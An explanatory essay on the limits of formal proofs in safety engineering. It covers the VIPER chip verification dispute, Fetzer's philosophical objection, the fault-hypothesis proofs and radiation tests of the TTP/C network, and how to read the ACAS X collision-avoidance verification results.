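HOL had no library of theorems about strings of bits, so someone would have had to build one before HOL could check even this easy case, and other operations were much less clear. Cohn judged that the research interest no longer justified the effort. She sent her derived results to the designers, who looked through them and found no obvious errors. In a passage that Brock and Hunt quote, she warned that the additions, subtractions and comparisons were "neither obviously correct nor incorrect".

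### Simulation at the level of gates

RSRE had linked the block model to the gates by a different method, which Pygott called intelligent exhaustion. Engineers simulate the block and its gates together and compare the outputs. To avoid trying every combination of inputs, they mark some inputs as unknown. An AND gate outputs 0 whenever one of its inputs is 0, so a single run with the other input unknown covers two cases. If the runs together cover every possible combination, the method is as good as testing them all. According to Pygott, it found errors in early designs that ordinary simulation would almost certainly have missed.

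Brock and Hunt gave three reasons for not accepting the results as a proof:

- RSRE used more than 6,000 patterns but never showed that they covered every case.
- The full 32-bit ALU was too large for the method. RSRE checked it as eight 4-bit slices and relied on ordinary engineering arguments to show that the slices worked together correctly.
- The simulations used a version of the block model in a hardware design language called ELLA, while Cohn worked from a hand translation into logic. No proof connected the two versions.

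The last of these would have remained even if both teams had finished, because Cohn's proof would have ended at one version of the block model and the simulations would have started from another.

The review concluded that "VIPER has not been formally verified", although RSRE had simulated the chip extensively and checked it informally. Computational Logic had a commercial interest in this conclusion because it was developing a proven processor of its own. But Cohn had already reached a similar conclusion about her own work, and MacKenzie reports that Cullyer repeatedly wrote "agreed" in the margins of a draft.

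NASA printed the designers' reply, by Kershaw, as a foreword to the review. Kershaw accepted that the upper-level proof was incomplete. He still thought intelligent exhaustion was sound, because it might reject a correct circuit but should never accept a faulty one, but he conceded that it "depends too much on human assiduity for comfort". RSRE had replaced it with an analysis tool, NODEN, and in August 1989 used it to recheck the low-level design of a newer version, VIPER 1A. NODEN confirmed everything except some comparators that were too large for it.

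Kershaw based his confidence in the chips on careful informal argument, simulation and tests of actual devices. RSRE was also paying for a second, independent gate-level design in a different technology, because no proof could cover the step from gates to silicon. A safety case could have cited all of this as sensible engineering.

### Advertising and the Charter lawsuit

Cohn quotes two advertising claims. One is that VIPER had "a formal specification and a proof that the chip conforms to it". She allows that this may only be loose wording, since nobody can prove anything about a chip itself. The other is that the gate-level design "has been proven to conform" to the specification. She writes that this could be called false, depending on the meaning of "proven", because she knew of no formal proof at or near gate level.

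Cullyer and Pygott, researchers at RSRE, had used similar language in a 1987 paper. They wrote that they had proved with formal methods that the gate-level versions conform to the top-level specification, but said in the body of the paper that part of the proof was still under construction. Journalists went further, and *New Scientist* called VIPER "the mathematically perfect chip".

The claims made about VIPER overstated its proof in ways that are possible with any finished theorem. They covered resets and time-outs, which the specification left out. They also dropped the assumptions about normal operation, treated a proof about a model as a proof about a chip, and relied on theorems that nobody had proved. In 1988, it would have been accurate to say that a machine-checked proof linked the two most abstract descriptions of VIPER but did not cover arithmetic, resets or time-outs.

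Charter Technologies, a small English firm, was one of the companies selling VIPER. In 1988 it signed a contract with the ministry to sell and support software tools for the chip, and bought a licence to develop and sell a prototyping system. Sales were poor for reasons that had little to do with proof. Customers preferred familiar processors, whose bugs they already knew, and VIPER was too slow and simple for many uses. By the time of the lawsuit, only one defence project and one civil project, a signalling system for Australian railway crossings, had adopted it.

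After Cohn and the NASA reviewers criticised the claim of proof, Charter asked the ministry for compensation. It then took its complaint to members of parliament and the press, and in January 1991 to the High Court. It alleged, among other things, that the claim of proof was a misrepresentation. The ministry contested the case vigorously, and Charter went into liquidation before the case was heard, so no court ruled on whether VIPER had a proof.

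Charter sued over a claim that both it and the defendant had made. According to Cohn's references, the sentence about a proof "that the chip conforms" appeared in a Charter brochure of December 1987 and on a registration form for a VIPER symposium at RSRE the next year. A reviewer who finds the same statement in a developer's literature and a supplier's brochure should check whether one copied the other before counting them as two sources.

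In *The fangs of the VIPER*, a *Nature* article on the affair, MacKenzie (1991) saw a fundamental disagreement about the meaning of "proof". His later book quotes Martyn Thomas, head of the software company Praxis, who defended VIPER by arguing that most of mathematics is unproven if only a fully formal derivation counts as proof. Thomas argued that the less formal standards that satisfy mathematicians should satisfy engineers too.

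VIPER lacked a complete proof even if informal arguments are allowed. Thomas had a point about formality, and a careful informal argument might well have been enough to connect the two versions of the block model, but it would still have had to cover every case. RSRE had not shown that its patterns did so, and nobody had shown by any method that the block model's subtractions and comparisons matched the specification.

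No one had found a design error in the chips when Charter sued. Researchers continued the proof work afterwards. MacKenzie lists studies of the ALU and a 1993 re-verification that combined theorem proving with symbolic simulation.

### Fetzer's argument that no machine can be proved correct

While Cohn was reporting these gaps, the philosopher James Fetzer was arguing that some gaps can never close. In *Program verification* (Fetzer, 1988), he accepts that deduction can verify algorithms, which are logical structures, but denies that it can verify programs, which are causal models of those structures. The argument has three steps:

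1. A mathematical proof can give certainty only about abstract objects.
2. A program running on a computer is part of a physical process, and people can know about physical processes only through observation, which is never certain.
3. Therefore, no proof can guarantee what a running program will do.

The argument applies equally to a processor. Kershaw cited Fetzer in his foreword and agreed that nobody could claim, in strict mathematical terms, to have proved a physical device.

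One of Fetzer's targets was a well-known statement by the computer scientist Tony Hoare that people can, in principle, work out all the consequences of executing a program from its text by deduction alone. Barwise quoted this statement in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), a survey of the debate over the limits of proof. A reader pointed out that the quotation left out Hoare's assumption that the program is executed "in any given environment". Barwise replied that his drafts had marked the omission with an ellipsis, which was apparently lost by accident.

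Critics of Fetzer mostly accepted that proofs about machines are uncertain, but they disputed how much this matters. William Bevier, Michael Smith and William Young argued that a physical AND gate behaves so much like the corresponding logical function that the difference is negligible. They wrote that anyone who rejected such models would also have to reject physical science, and they saw the goal of verification as highly accurate prediction, not certainty. John Dobson and Brian Randell argued that advocates of verification had oversold it, but also that Fetzer had missed that a proof can be good evidence a program will work without guaranteeing it.

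Barwise argued that verification is a form of applied mathematics. Its theorems are about a model, and they apply to the world to the extent that the model fits it. He thought that models of computers fit rather well, and was more concerned about models of a computer's surroundings and users. He noted that many faults in working systems come from situations the designers did not foresee. Fetzer later wrote in an online discussion that he had always accepted verification as a branch of applied mathematics, so he and his critics disagreed much less than the tone of the debate suggested.

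*Fetzer* (Ladkin, 2019), a message to a system safety mailing list, gives a short counterexample to the claim that verifying real programs is impossible. Suppose the specification is logically equivalent to "true". Every program satisfies it, including one that runs on real hardware, and the proof takes a single step. This refutes the claim in its most general form, but the proof would be useless in a safety case because the specification permits any behaviour. A useful specification forbids some behaviour, and when it describes something like VIPER's instruction set, only physical evidence can show that a particular chip will comply.

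Fetzer's argument establishes that a safety case needs such evidence for every claim about a device, however good the proof. It helps much less in judging a particular proof, because it applies equally to a VIPER with a complete chain of proofs and to the one RSRE built. Nearly all the faults that Cohn and the NASA reviewers found were above the level of silicon, where more mathematics could have fixed them. A complete proof down to the gates would still have been useful, because it would have ruled out a class of design errors that running several identical chips cannot protect against.

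Rushby later answered that the hazards are real but that assessors can weigh them, and he has proposed numerical weights for the remaining doubt. Under his approach, which assesses a proof's assumptions separately, VIPER's assessors would have asked how often a reset could arrive mid-instruction, how closely the manufacturers' circuits followed the block model, and how thoroughly anyone had tested the finished chips.

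## Proofs that assume only certain faults: the TTP/C control network

Unlike VIPER's proofs, several proofs about TTP/C, a communication network for aircraft and cars, were finished. They were also machine-checked, but each allowed for only certain kinds of fault. When researchers irradiated a TTP/C controller, it produced faults of another kind, and one damaged controller could disable healthy ones.

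### A network that runs on a timetable

TTP/C is the core protocol of the Time-Triggered Architecture (TTA), which Hermann Kopetz and colleagues developed at the Technical University of Vienna and the company TTTech brought to market. It was designed for systems such as brake-by-wire, where the pedal controls the brakes through electronic signals. Each wheel has its own computer, and if one brake fails, the computers at the other wheels must agree on which one it was so that they can adjust their braking force to compensate.

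*An Overview of Formal Verification For the Time-Triggered Architecture* (Rushby, 2002) describes the main algorithms. A computer and its TTP/C controller form a node. Nodes take turns to broadcast in short time slots, following a schedule fixed in advance, and a round ends when every node has had its turn. If a slot passes in silence, the other nodes can detect that the node assigned to it has a problem. This requires clocks that agree closely, so the nodes resynchronise several hundred times a second.

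To resynchronise, a node compares each message's arrival time with the schedule to measure how far the sender's clock is from its own. It takes four recent differences, drops the smallest and the largest, and corrects its clock by the average of the other two. Suppose the differences are −3, 1, 2 and 40 microseconds. A plain average would give a correction of 10, but dropping the extremes gives 1.5. If at most one of the four clocks is faulty, the faulty reading is either dropped or lies between two good ones.

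The method even tolerates a Byzantine fault, in which a component gives different information to different observers. The name comes from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease about generals who must agree on a plan although some may be traitors.

Each node also keeps a membership list of the nodes that appear to be working. Messages are too short to carry the whole list, so the sender includes it in the calculation of a checksum. The receiver repeats the calculation with its own list. If the lists differ, the checksums normally don't match and the receiver rejects the message. The protocol uses these checks in two ways:

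- After broadcasting, a node examines the next two messages. If the first comes from a node whose list omits it, then either its own transmission failed or that node failed to receive it. The list behind the second message settles which.
- Each node counts the messages it has accepted and rejected since its last broadcast, starting with one acceptance for itself. At its next slot it shuts down unless the acceptances outnumber the rejections. This rule, called clique avoidance, is meant to stop the network from splitting into groups that reject each other's messages.

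### What the proofs covered

A fault hypothesis is the list of kinds and numbers of faults that a proof of fault tolerance allows for. Rushby gives the general form of such a proof:

$$\text{fault hypothesis satisfied} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{acceptable behaviour}$$

As with any other assumption, engineers need separate evidence, here from experiments or statistics, that the hypothesis is likely enough to hold in service.

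The kind of fault matters as much as the number. For an older clock algorithm, Rushby proved that $n$ clocks can withstand a mixture of faults if:

$$n > 3a + 2s + m$$

Here $a$ is the number of arbitrary (Byzantine) faults, $s$ is the number of symmetric faults, and $m$ is the number of manifest faults. A symmetric fault looks the same to every healthy node, and a manifest fault is one that every healthy node can detect. Three clocks can therefore tolerate two manifest faults or one symmetric fault, but not one Byzantine fault. A claim that a system "tolerates one fault" is incomplete unless it specifies the kind of fault.

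By 2002, researchers had proved these results about parts of TTP/C:

| Part | Result | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Clock synchronisation | The healthy clocks stay together despite any single fault | At least four good clocks |
| Message timing | If one healthy node accepts a message, they all do | Clocks within a set maximum difference; a separate device that blocks badly timed messages |
| Membership | Healthy nodes have the same list, which includes all of them and at most one faulty node | Faults at least two rounds apart; each lost message is lost by every receiver or by exactly one |
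| Clique avoidance | The nodes return to agreement after several messages reach only some receivers | The rule is analysed apart from the rest of the membership algorithm |

Rushby also lists cases that nobody had proved, including starting the network, readmitting a node after a restart, and operating with fewer than four good clocks. For faults that corrupt a node's memory, he had verified recovery only in a simplified algorithm.

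Nobody had verified how the algorithms work together either. Clock synchronisation uses the membership list to exclude faulty nodes, while the membership algorithm uses synchronised clocks to tell when a message is due. Rushby thought this apparent circularity was harmless, because each algorithm relies on what the other did in an earlier round. He named a proof rule that should work, but left the proof as a future challenge.

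Later descriptions were less careful. *Dependability assessment of by-wire control systems using fault injection* (Blanc, Bonastre and Gil) says that the protocol "has been comprehensively verified by formal methods" and cites TTTech's own documents. *The Formal Verification of a Reintegration Protocol* (Pike and Johnson, 2005) calls TTA "fully formally-verified" in the same sentence that lists the readmission of nodes as future work. Pike and Johnson had proved a readmission protocol correct for SPIDER, a different network developed at NASA, in models with up to four monitored nodes. They note in a footnote that every proof of fault tolerance has to assume something about the kinds and maximum number of faults.

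### Radiation tests on the controllers

From 2000 to 2002, a European Union project called Fault Injection for TTA did the experimental work that the proofs had left undone. According to its record in CORDIS, the EU's research database, the project aimed to test the architecture on a prototype TTP/C chip and find weaknesses to correct.

For *Heavy-ion Fault Injection in the Time-triggered Communication Protocol* (2003), Sivencrona, Johannessen and colleagues built clusters of four and five nodes on a shared broadcast bus and irradiated one node with heavy ions. Faults in that node caused inconsistencies between the others and could endanger the whole cluster. A cluster's vulnerability also seemed to depend on its size, and the team thought this needed further analysis.

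NASA's *Test Stories*, a collection of cases in which redundant systems failed to agree, reports only that there were several system failures in many thousands of runs. Even an exact count would not give the failure rate per hour of driving or flight, because the tests used a radiation source to cause faults much more often than they occur in service. The tests showed that such failures can happen and how they develop.

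The ions flipped bits in the chip's registers and memory. In the most common type of Byzantine failure, the flipped bits were in the registers that keep time for the controller, so the controller transmitted slightly too early or too late. Engineers call this a slightly-off-specification fault because the signal is so close to the limit that some receivers accept it and others reject it.

The protocol did well against simpler faults. Blanc and colleagues disturbed individual pins of TTP/C chips in a four-node cluster running a brake-by-wire simulation from Volvo. The protocol kept the nodes consistent in all 3,000 experiments with single faults on the communication pins. Slightly-off-specification failures appeared when the team disturbed both redundant channels at once.

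### How one late message expels healthy nodes

A receiver accepts a message only if it arrives within a window around the expected time. In *A Membership Agreement Algorithm Detecting and Tolerating Asymmetric Timing Faults*, Sivencrona, Persson and Torin use a window of 20 microticks (very short units of the controller's clock) on either side of that time. They describe a five-node example in which nodes A to E broadcast in alphabetical order and B is faulty.

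To put illustrative numbers on it, suppose that B transmits 20 microticks late. The clocks of A and C are 2 microticks fast, so they measure the message as 22 late and reject it. The clocks of D and E are 2 microticks slow, so they measure 18 and accept it. All four clocks are within tolerance. A and C now remove B from their lists, while D and E keep it. The rest of the round follows from the checksum rule:

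| Sender | Nodes that accept the message | Nodes that reject it |
|---|---|---|
| B | D, E | A, C |
| C | A | B, D, E |
| D | B, E | A, C |
| E | B, D | A, C |

B also checks the two messages after its own. C's list omits B, but D's list includes B and omits C. Under the protocol's rules, this means B transmitted correctly and C failed to receive the message.

When A's turn comes again, it has accepted two messages (its own and C's) and rejected three, so it shuts down. B has accepted three and rejected one, so it continues. C has accepted only its own message and also shuts down. The network now consists of D, E and the faulty node. If A and C had been controlling brakes, two wheels would have dropped out of the network although nothing was wrong at either.

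Nodes that shut down this way can restart and rejoin, so the network recovers if the timing fault was momentary. But in several of the radiation tests, the fault persisted and the irradiated controller kept dividing the remaining nodes until the system failed.

These events do not contradict the proofs. The membership proof assumes that when a message is lost, either every receiver misses it or exactly one does, but two of four receivers missed B's message. Rushby's overview had already listed such asymmetric faults as outside the hypothesis. Clique avoidance restored agreement and excluded some healthy nodes in the process, as it was designed to do.

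The clock synchronisation proof does cover a Byzantine fault like B's. But as NASA points out, the clock algorithm depended on the membership service, which stopped nodes with different membership lists from communicating. The clock algorithm could have tolerated the fault on its own, but it failed because of an interaction that nobody had verified. A safety case that cited both proofs would also have needed an argument that the algorithms work together. Sivencrona, Johannessen and Torin (2003), in *Protocol Membership Agreement in Distributed Communication System*, attribute the failures partly to overly strict fault-handling rules.

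Blanc and colleagues found a failure with a different cause in the first-generation chip, the C1. A stray pulse just before a real message could make a receiver count two invalid messages in one slot. In a cluster of four, this sometimes left every node without a majority of valid messages, and all four shut down in turn. The membership proofs did not apply to this case, because their hypotheses cover missing messages but not extra ones. The next version of the protocol, used in the C2 chip, counts slots instead of messages, so each slot can add at most one to the count.

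### Guardians and the proofs about them

As one possible remedy, Sivencrona, Persson and Torin proposed changing the membership algorithm so that nodes flag any message that arrives 10 to 20 microticks from its expected time. If another node's membership list then differs on the flagged sender, a node can drop that sender instead of the node whose list differs. In simulations based on the logs of the radiation tests, the cluster always stayed synchronised, although it sometimes lost a healthy node along with the faulty one.

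TTP/C's developers instead relied on guardians, devices that block a node's messages if they break the rules. Let $\Pi$ be the largest possible difference between two synchronised clocks. In the timing rules that Rushby describes, receivers open their windows at the start of the slot and close them $4\Pi$ after the message's allotted duration. The guardian opens its window $\Pi$ after the start and closes it $3\Pi$ after the allotted duration. Its window is therefore at least $\Pi$ inside the receivers' windows at both ends, so a message that passes through it complete is on time for every receiver, even one whose clock differs from the guardian's by $\Pi$.

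This protection depends on a guardian that fails independently of the node it supervises. The C1 chip contained both the guardian and the rest of the controller, so a single source of radiation could affect both. In the later star layout, every node connects to a central hub on each channel, and the guardian is in the hub.

In *Evaluation of Fault Handling of the Time-Triggered Architecture* (2003), Ademaj, Sivencrona and colleagues repeated the radiation and software experiments that had spread errors on the bus, this time using a star network, and observed no spread of errors to healthy nodes. TTTech also made later chips less sensitive to radiation, for example by adding parity checks, which detect single flipped bits, and by moving the controller's internal program from rewritable to read-only memory.

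A later proof shows exactly what the guardian contributes. In *Modular Formal Analysis of the Central Guardian in the Time-Triggered Architecture*, Pfeifer and von Henke (2007) used the PVS theorem prover to verify that healthy nodes agree on which messages are correct. They first proved this for a network without guardians. That proof needs assumptions about faulty nodes that nothing in such a network enforces, for example that a faulty node never sends a correct message in another node's slot.

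In the version with guardians, they replaced these assumptions with ones about the guardian. One of them is:

$$p \neq \text{sender}(n) \,\wedge\, g(c) \in NF_n \;\Rightarrow\; \text{relay}(n, g(c), p) = \text{null}$$

The model assumes that if a channel's guardian is non-faulty in a given slot, it relays nothing from any node except the scheduled sender. It also assumes that such a guardian relays a correct message from the scheduled sender and blocks one that starts at the wrong time. Healthy nodes are assumed to be synchronised and to have the same membership list. The model takes these two properties from the other algorithms and does not prove them.

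Engineers often describe guardians as turning arbitrary faults into faults that the protocol tolerates. Pfeifer and von Henke wanted to prove this directly but found it too difficult. Instead, they proved that the network has the required properties if the guardian works and a weaker fault hypothesis holds. This is enough to establish agreement between healthy nodes, but a safety case should cite the theorem they proved rather than the more general description.

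The proof also gives the same result for guardians on a bus and in a hub, provided that both follow the same rules, so it can't explain why the star did better in the tests. The star probably did better because a particle that hits a node cannot at the same time hit a guardian in a separate hub. In the formula, this makes $g(c) \in NF_n$ more likely to be true when the node is faulty. The guardian can still fail. According to NASA's account, the remedy requires that it fail only in detectable ways and without undermining the checksums that protect messages from end to end, and this has to be shown by exhaustive testing.

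### Asymmetric faults in service

Asymmetric faults have caused incidents outside the laboratory, so a safety case that excludes them from its fault hypothesis as too rare to matter is hard to defend. *Byzantine Fault Tolerance, from Theory to Reality*, a 2003 paper by Kevin Driscoll, Brendan Hall, Håkan Sivencrona and Phil Zumsteg, collects examples. According to RVS, a research group in Bielefeld, the paper describes a series of incidents in the control system of a major fly-by-wire airliner that almost got the type grounded. RVS suggests that engineers were slow to take Byzantine faults seriously partly because full protection needs so many processors.

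NASA describes a well-documented case from May 2008, when a Space Shuttle was being fuelled for mission STS-124. One of its four main computers began to disagree with the other three, and three seconds later a second computer disagreed with all the rest. During troubleshooting the last two also disagreed with each other, so no two computers agreed. All four were working correctly. A cracked diode in a unit that sent them data had shortened some of the electrical pulses, and the computers' receivers differed slightly in how short a pulse they could detect. Four computers are enough to tolerate one Byzantine fault, but the shuttle's fault-handling algorithms had not been designed correctly to do so.

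Radiation also still causes faults in service. According to AirlineRatings' *How did 6000 Airbus aircraft end up grounded?*, investigators in late 2025 linked a brief uncontrolled descent to cosmic radiation and a vulnerable flight-control computer, which led to a mass recall of Airbus A320-family aircraft.

Asymmetric faults can occur without broken hardware. In June 2020, an Airbus A330 lost all three of its primary flight computers while landing at Taipei and stopped with ten metres of runway left. *What do Byzantine Generals and Airbus Airliners Have in Common?* (Daniels, 2022) attributes the computer failure to the Byzantine generals problem. Each computer has two channels that check one another. According to *A real-world Byzantine failure*, a post to a system safety mailing list, the official report found that the channels were not synchronised closely enough, so they read different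 values of the same inputs and disagreed.

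## A proof that assumes straight flight: the ACAS X collision avoidance system

Like the TTP/C proofs, which left out certain kinds of fault, a proof about ACAS X covers only some cases. ACAS X warns airline pilots of an imminent collision, and the proof assumes, among other things, that neither aircraft turns. The researchers stated this limit and several others themselves. They also compared their proof with the real system and got a figure of 97.7%, which a careless summary could easily turn into a much stronger claim.

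### From hand-written rules to a table of scores

Collision avoidance systems are the last layer of protection after air traffic control, and are most active in the final minute before a possible collision. Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which projects both aircraft forward in straight lines and applies a large set of if-then rules. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains that TCAS gives many unnecessary alerts in dense traffic. Engineers have struggled to fix this because even a small change to the rules can have effects that are hard to predict.

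The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) therefore began a complete redesign, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X. Its designers specify which outcomes are bad and how bad they are, and a computer works out the advice:

1. The designers model an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which the current situation and the chosen action determine the probabilities of what happens next. The model includes the chances that each aircraft will climb, descend or turn.
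2. They attach a large penalty to a near mid-air collision and a small one to each advisory, since advisories disturb pilots.
3. An optimisation calculates the expected total score of every possible advisory at each point on a grid of situations. The result is the score table.
4. In flight, ACAS X estimates the situation, interpolates between the nearest grid points and issues the advisory with the best score. It first applies "online" corrections for matters the table leaves out, such as the ground or coordination with another aircraft's system.

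A near mid-air collision (NMAC) occurs when two aircraft are within 500 ft of each other horizontally and 100 ft vertically. These limits form a puck-shaped zone around each aircraft that no other aircraft should enter.

The version for airliners, ACAS Xa, gives only vertical advisories, such as "climb at 1,500 ft/min or more" or "do not climb". If its logic calls for no action, the output is "clear of conflict". Because the optimisation balances the risk of collision against unnecessary alerts, the best-scoring advisory isn't always the one that keeps the aircraft furthest apart.

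### What a safe region guarantees

No system can prevent every NMAC, because two aircraft flying head-on at the same altitude may already be too close for any manoeuvre to separate them in time. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) therefore asked when a given advisory is certain to work. They call these situations the advisory's safe region.

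Their answer depends on these assumptions about the aircraft with ACAS X (the "ownship") and the other aircraft (the "intruder"):

- The ownship knows the positions and velocities of both aircraft exactly.
- Neither aircraft turns or changes its horizontal speed.
- The intruder also keeps a constant vertical speed, which rules out an intruder that is following advisories of its own.
- The ownship's pilot starts to comply within a set delay, accelerates vertically at no less than a quarter of gravity (g/4) until the aircraft reaches the advised speed, and keeps following the advisory until a new one arrives.

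Since both aircraft fly straight, the problem reduces to a single vertical plane. For a climb advisory, the researchers consider the pilot who complies as little as the rules allow. Let $v$ be the current vertical speed, $v_f$ the advised one and $a$ the minimum acceleration. If this pilot responds at once, the height gained after $t$ seconds is:

$$H(t) = \begin{cases} vt + \tfrac{1}{2}at^2 & \text{while } t < (v_f - v)/a \\[4pt] v_f t - \dfrac{(v_f - v)^2}{2a} & \text{afterwards} \end{cases}$$

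The advisory is safe if this path is more than 100 ft above the intruder whenever the two aircraft are within 500 ft horizontally, because any other pilot who complies will fly at least as high.

Two aircraft flying level at the same altitude, 4,000 ft apart and closing at 400 ft/s, will be within 500 ft horizontally after 8.75 s. A pilot who immediately obeys "climb at 1,500 ft/min" (25 ft/s) will have gained 180 ft by then, so the situation is in the safe region. A pilot who flies level for 5 s before responding will have gained only 55 ft, which results in an NMAC. The version of the model with a delay is stricter still, because it allows the pilot to accelerate up or down at g/3 while waiting.

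Jeannin and colleagues proved their result in KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. The theorem has the form:

$$p \Rightarrow [\alpha]\,q$$

If the intruder starts in the safe region for the first advisory ($p$), there is no NMAC ($q$) after any possible run of the encounter model ($\alpha$). In the model, the pilot can choose any compliant acceleration, and new advisories can replace old ones if they are also safe. The proof therefore covers infinitely many flight paths, which simulation cannot do. It also leaves the size of the puck, the accelerations and the delay as symbols, so engineers can reuse it when the design changes.

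The score table is not part of this theorem, which describes an adviser that issues only safe advisories. Nothing in the design of ACAS X restricts it to safe advisories.

### Checking the real table

To connect the two, Jeannin and colleagues went through the score table of run 13, then the current version. Its grid combines 101 horizontal distances, 45 vertical distances, 25 vertical speeds for each aircraft, 187 speeds and 37 angles for their relative horizontal motion, and 33 states that record the previous advisory and whether the pilot is following it. This gives 648,591,384,375 grid points.

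At each point, the team compared the table's advisory with the safe regions. They had derived explicit formulas for the regions' boundaries and proved them equivalent to the original definition, so each comparison took only simple arithmetic. A point counted as a counterexample if the table's advisory failed the test and another available advisory would have passed.

| Pilot's response | Safe or unresolvable | Counterexamples |
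|---|---|---|
| After 3 s | 97.7% (about 633.4 billion points) | 2.3% (about 15.2 billion points) |
| Immediate | 97.6% (about 633.0 billion points) | 2.4% (about 15.6 billion points) |

### What the 97.7% includes

The claim "97.7% of ACAS X's advice is proved safe" would be wrong in a safety case, even though the theorem is sound and the arithmetic is right.

The figure includes "unresolvable" points, at which no available advisory passes the test, along with the safe points. Grouping them suited the study's aim of finding places where the table could do better. But it makes the figure unsuitable as a measure of safety, because an NMAC may be unavoidable at the unresolvable points.

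The team's longer paper, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016), counts them separately. It reports results for the roughly 196 billion grid points at which the previous output was "clear of conflict". With a 3-second delay that allowed accelerations of up to g/3, 14.95 billion of these points were counterexamples and another 11.59 billion were unresolvable. The table's advisory passed at the remaining points, about 86% of the total. This shows how much the headline number depends on what one counts, but it does not correct the 97.7% because it covers a different set of points.

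The percentage also counts grid points rather than encounters. At distances above about 5,700 ft, an intruder whose relative path is even 5 degrees off a direct line will pass more than 500 ft to one side. On the grid, 71 of the 101 distances are above this. The angles are 5 degrees apart, and 35 of the 37 are at least 5 degrees off the line. About two-thirds of all grid points therefore cannot lead to an NMAC in the model, whatever the table advises. Counting them raises the percentage but doesn't measure the quality of the advice.

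Real aircraft are almost never exactly at a grid point, and interpolation can produce advice that appears at none of the neighbouring points. Take an invented example with three advisories and two adjacent points:

| | Climb | Descend | Do not climb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at point A | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Score at point B | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Interpolated score halfway between | 5 | 5 | 6 |

The table advises "climb" at point A and "descend" at neighbouring point B. Halfway between them, the advice is "do not climb", which a check of only A and B would not test. For this reason, Jeannin and colleagues call the comparison a "(thorough) test" of the table and "not a verification". They outlined a way to check the whole space between neighbouring points but had not yet carried it out.

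The comparison also left out the online corrections, because including them would have made an already enormous calculation several orders of magnitude larger. It assumed that ACAS X had exact information about the situation. Katz and colleagues explain that in flight, the system represents its uncertainty with a set of weighted samples of where the aircraft might be. This is one of its main improvements over TCAS, which uses a single best estimate. The check therefore tested the table under simpler conditions than it was designed for.

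The 2.3% of advice that fails the test is not necessarily dangerous. The safe-region conditions are sufficient to prevent an NMAC, but nobody has proved that they are necessary. The test also assumes the worst about the pilot during the delay, and rejects any advisory that would be unsafe if the pilot followed it indefinitely. ACAS X can issue a new advisory every second, and would correct many of the rejected ones in time.

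### The do-not-climb counterexample

One published counterexample is simple enough to check by hand. The aircraft are flying head-on, 4,000 ft apart horizontally and closing at 180 ft/s. The intruder is 1,200 ft higher and descending at 3,000 ft/min (50 ft/s), while the ownship is climbing at the same rate. The table's advisory for the ownship's pilot is not to climb.

They will meet horizontally after 4,000/180 = 22.2 s. If the pilot ignores the advisory, the ownship climbs 1,111 ft in that time and the intruder descends 1,111 ft. If the pilot obeys at once, the ownship slows its climb at g/4, or about 8.04 ft/s², and gains only:

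$$\frac{50^2}{2 \times 8.04} \approx 155 \text{ ft}$$

before it levels off. The heights below are relative to the ownship's starting altitude:

| Time | Horizontal distance | Intruder's height | Ownship's height if it keeps climbing | Ownship's height if it levels off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 4,000 ft | 1,200 ft | 0 ft | 0 ft |
| 12 s | 1,840 ft | 600 ft | 600 ft | 155 ft |
| 19.4 s | 500 ft | 228 ft | 972 ft | 155 ft |
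| 22.2 s | 0 ft | 89 ft | 1,111 ft | 155 ft |

If the ownship keeps climbing, it safely crosses the intruder's altitude after 12 s, while the aircraft are still 1,840 ft apart, and ends up about 1,000 ft above the intruder. If it follows the advisory and levels off, a near mid-air collision (NMAC) occurs after 19.4 s, when the aircraft come within 500 ft horizontally with only about 73 ft between them vertically. At 20.9 s they are at the same altitude and about 240 ft apart. When they meet horizontally, the vertical gap is 66 ft.

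Jeannin and colleagues traced the problem mainly to inaccurate estimates of horizontal timing in the table, and the developers began to improve that part of the system. This is an achievement for formal methods, because the researchers worked with the development team while the design could still change, and they used the proof as an independent standard for judging a table far too large for anyone to inspect.

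Simulation could also reveal this kind of fault. The 2016 paper describes a very similar do-not-climb case and reports that the ACAS X team had also found it that way. It adds that the NMAC occurs only if no later advisory strengthens or reverses the first.

Jeannin and colleagues defined a weaker condition to account for later advisories. An advisory is "safeable" if a follow-up can still prevent an NMAC. This reduced the number of counterexamples from about 15 billion to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations. The remaining cases deserve more attention because it may already be too late for any follow-up to prevent an NMAC.

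In one case, the ownship is descending at 2,000 ft/min. An intruder 300 ft above it and 1,500 ft away is descending at 3,000 ft/min. The table advises the pilot to maintain the descent. The strongest descent ACAS X can order afterwards is 2,500 ft/min, which is still slower than the intruder's, so the intruder comes down on top of the ownship. Advising the pilot to climb at the start would have avoided this. The team turned such cases into test encounters for the developers.

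### Intruders that manoeuvre

Most aircraft fly straight most of the time, but a pilot who sees another aircraft approaching may well manoeuvre. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2022), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, removed part of the straight-flight assumption by modelling the encounter as a game. The ownship's pilot tries to avoid an NMAC, while the intruder can make any move within set limits. They proved that the ownship has a winning strategy whenever the advisory meets the safe-region condition for that version of the game.

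The new theorem extends the earlier one in one respect but is weaker in another. It proves only that at least one suitable response exists, whereas the earlier theorem covers every pilot who complies with the advisory.

The strategy against an intruder that changes its vertical speed shows why this matters. Let $a_{lo}$ be the minimum acceleration that ACAS X expects of a pilot, and $c$ the greatest vertical acceleration of the intruder. The ownship has no measurement of the intruder's acceleration, so it must allow for the worst. In the strategy from the proof, it accelerates in the advised direction at:

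$$a_{lo} + c$$

until it reaches the required vertical speed relative to the intruder. If both terms are g/4, the pilot must accelerate at g/2, twice what ACAS X assumes for an ordinary advisory. A pilot who responds at g/4 is complying fully with ACAS X, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that this response will work. "ACAS X is proved safe against manoeuvring intruders" would therefore replace a claim about what a pilot could do with one about what pilots will do.

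The proofs still require the intruder to be less manoeuvrable than the ownship. In the model with horizontal manoeuvres, the intruder can change how fast the two aircraft approach each other but cannot turn round completely. The ownship cannot manoeuvre horizontally. The model with follow-up advisories allows the intruder to manoeuvre vertically but not horizontally, and Cleaveland and colleagues leave combining follow-up advisories with horizontal manoeuvres to future work.

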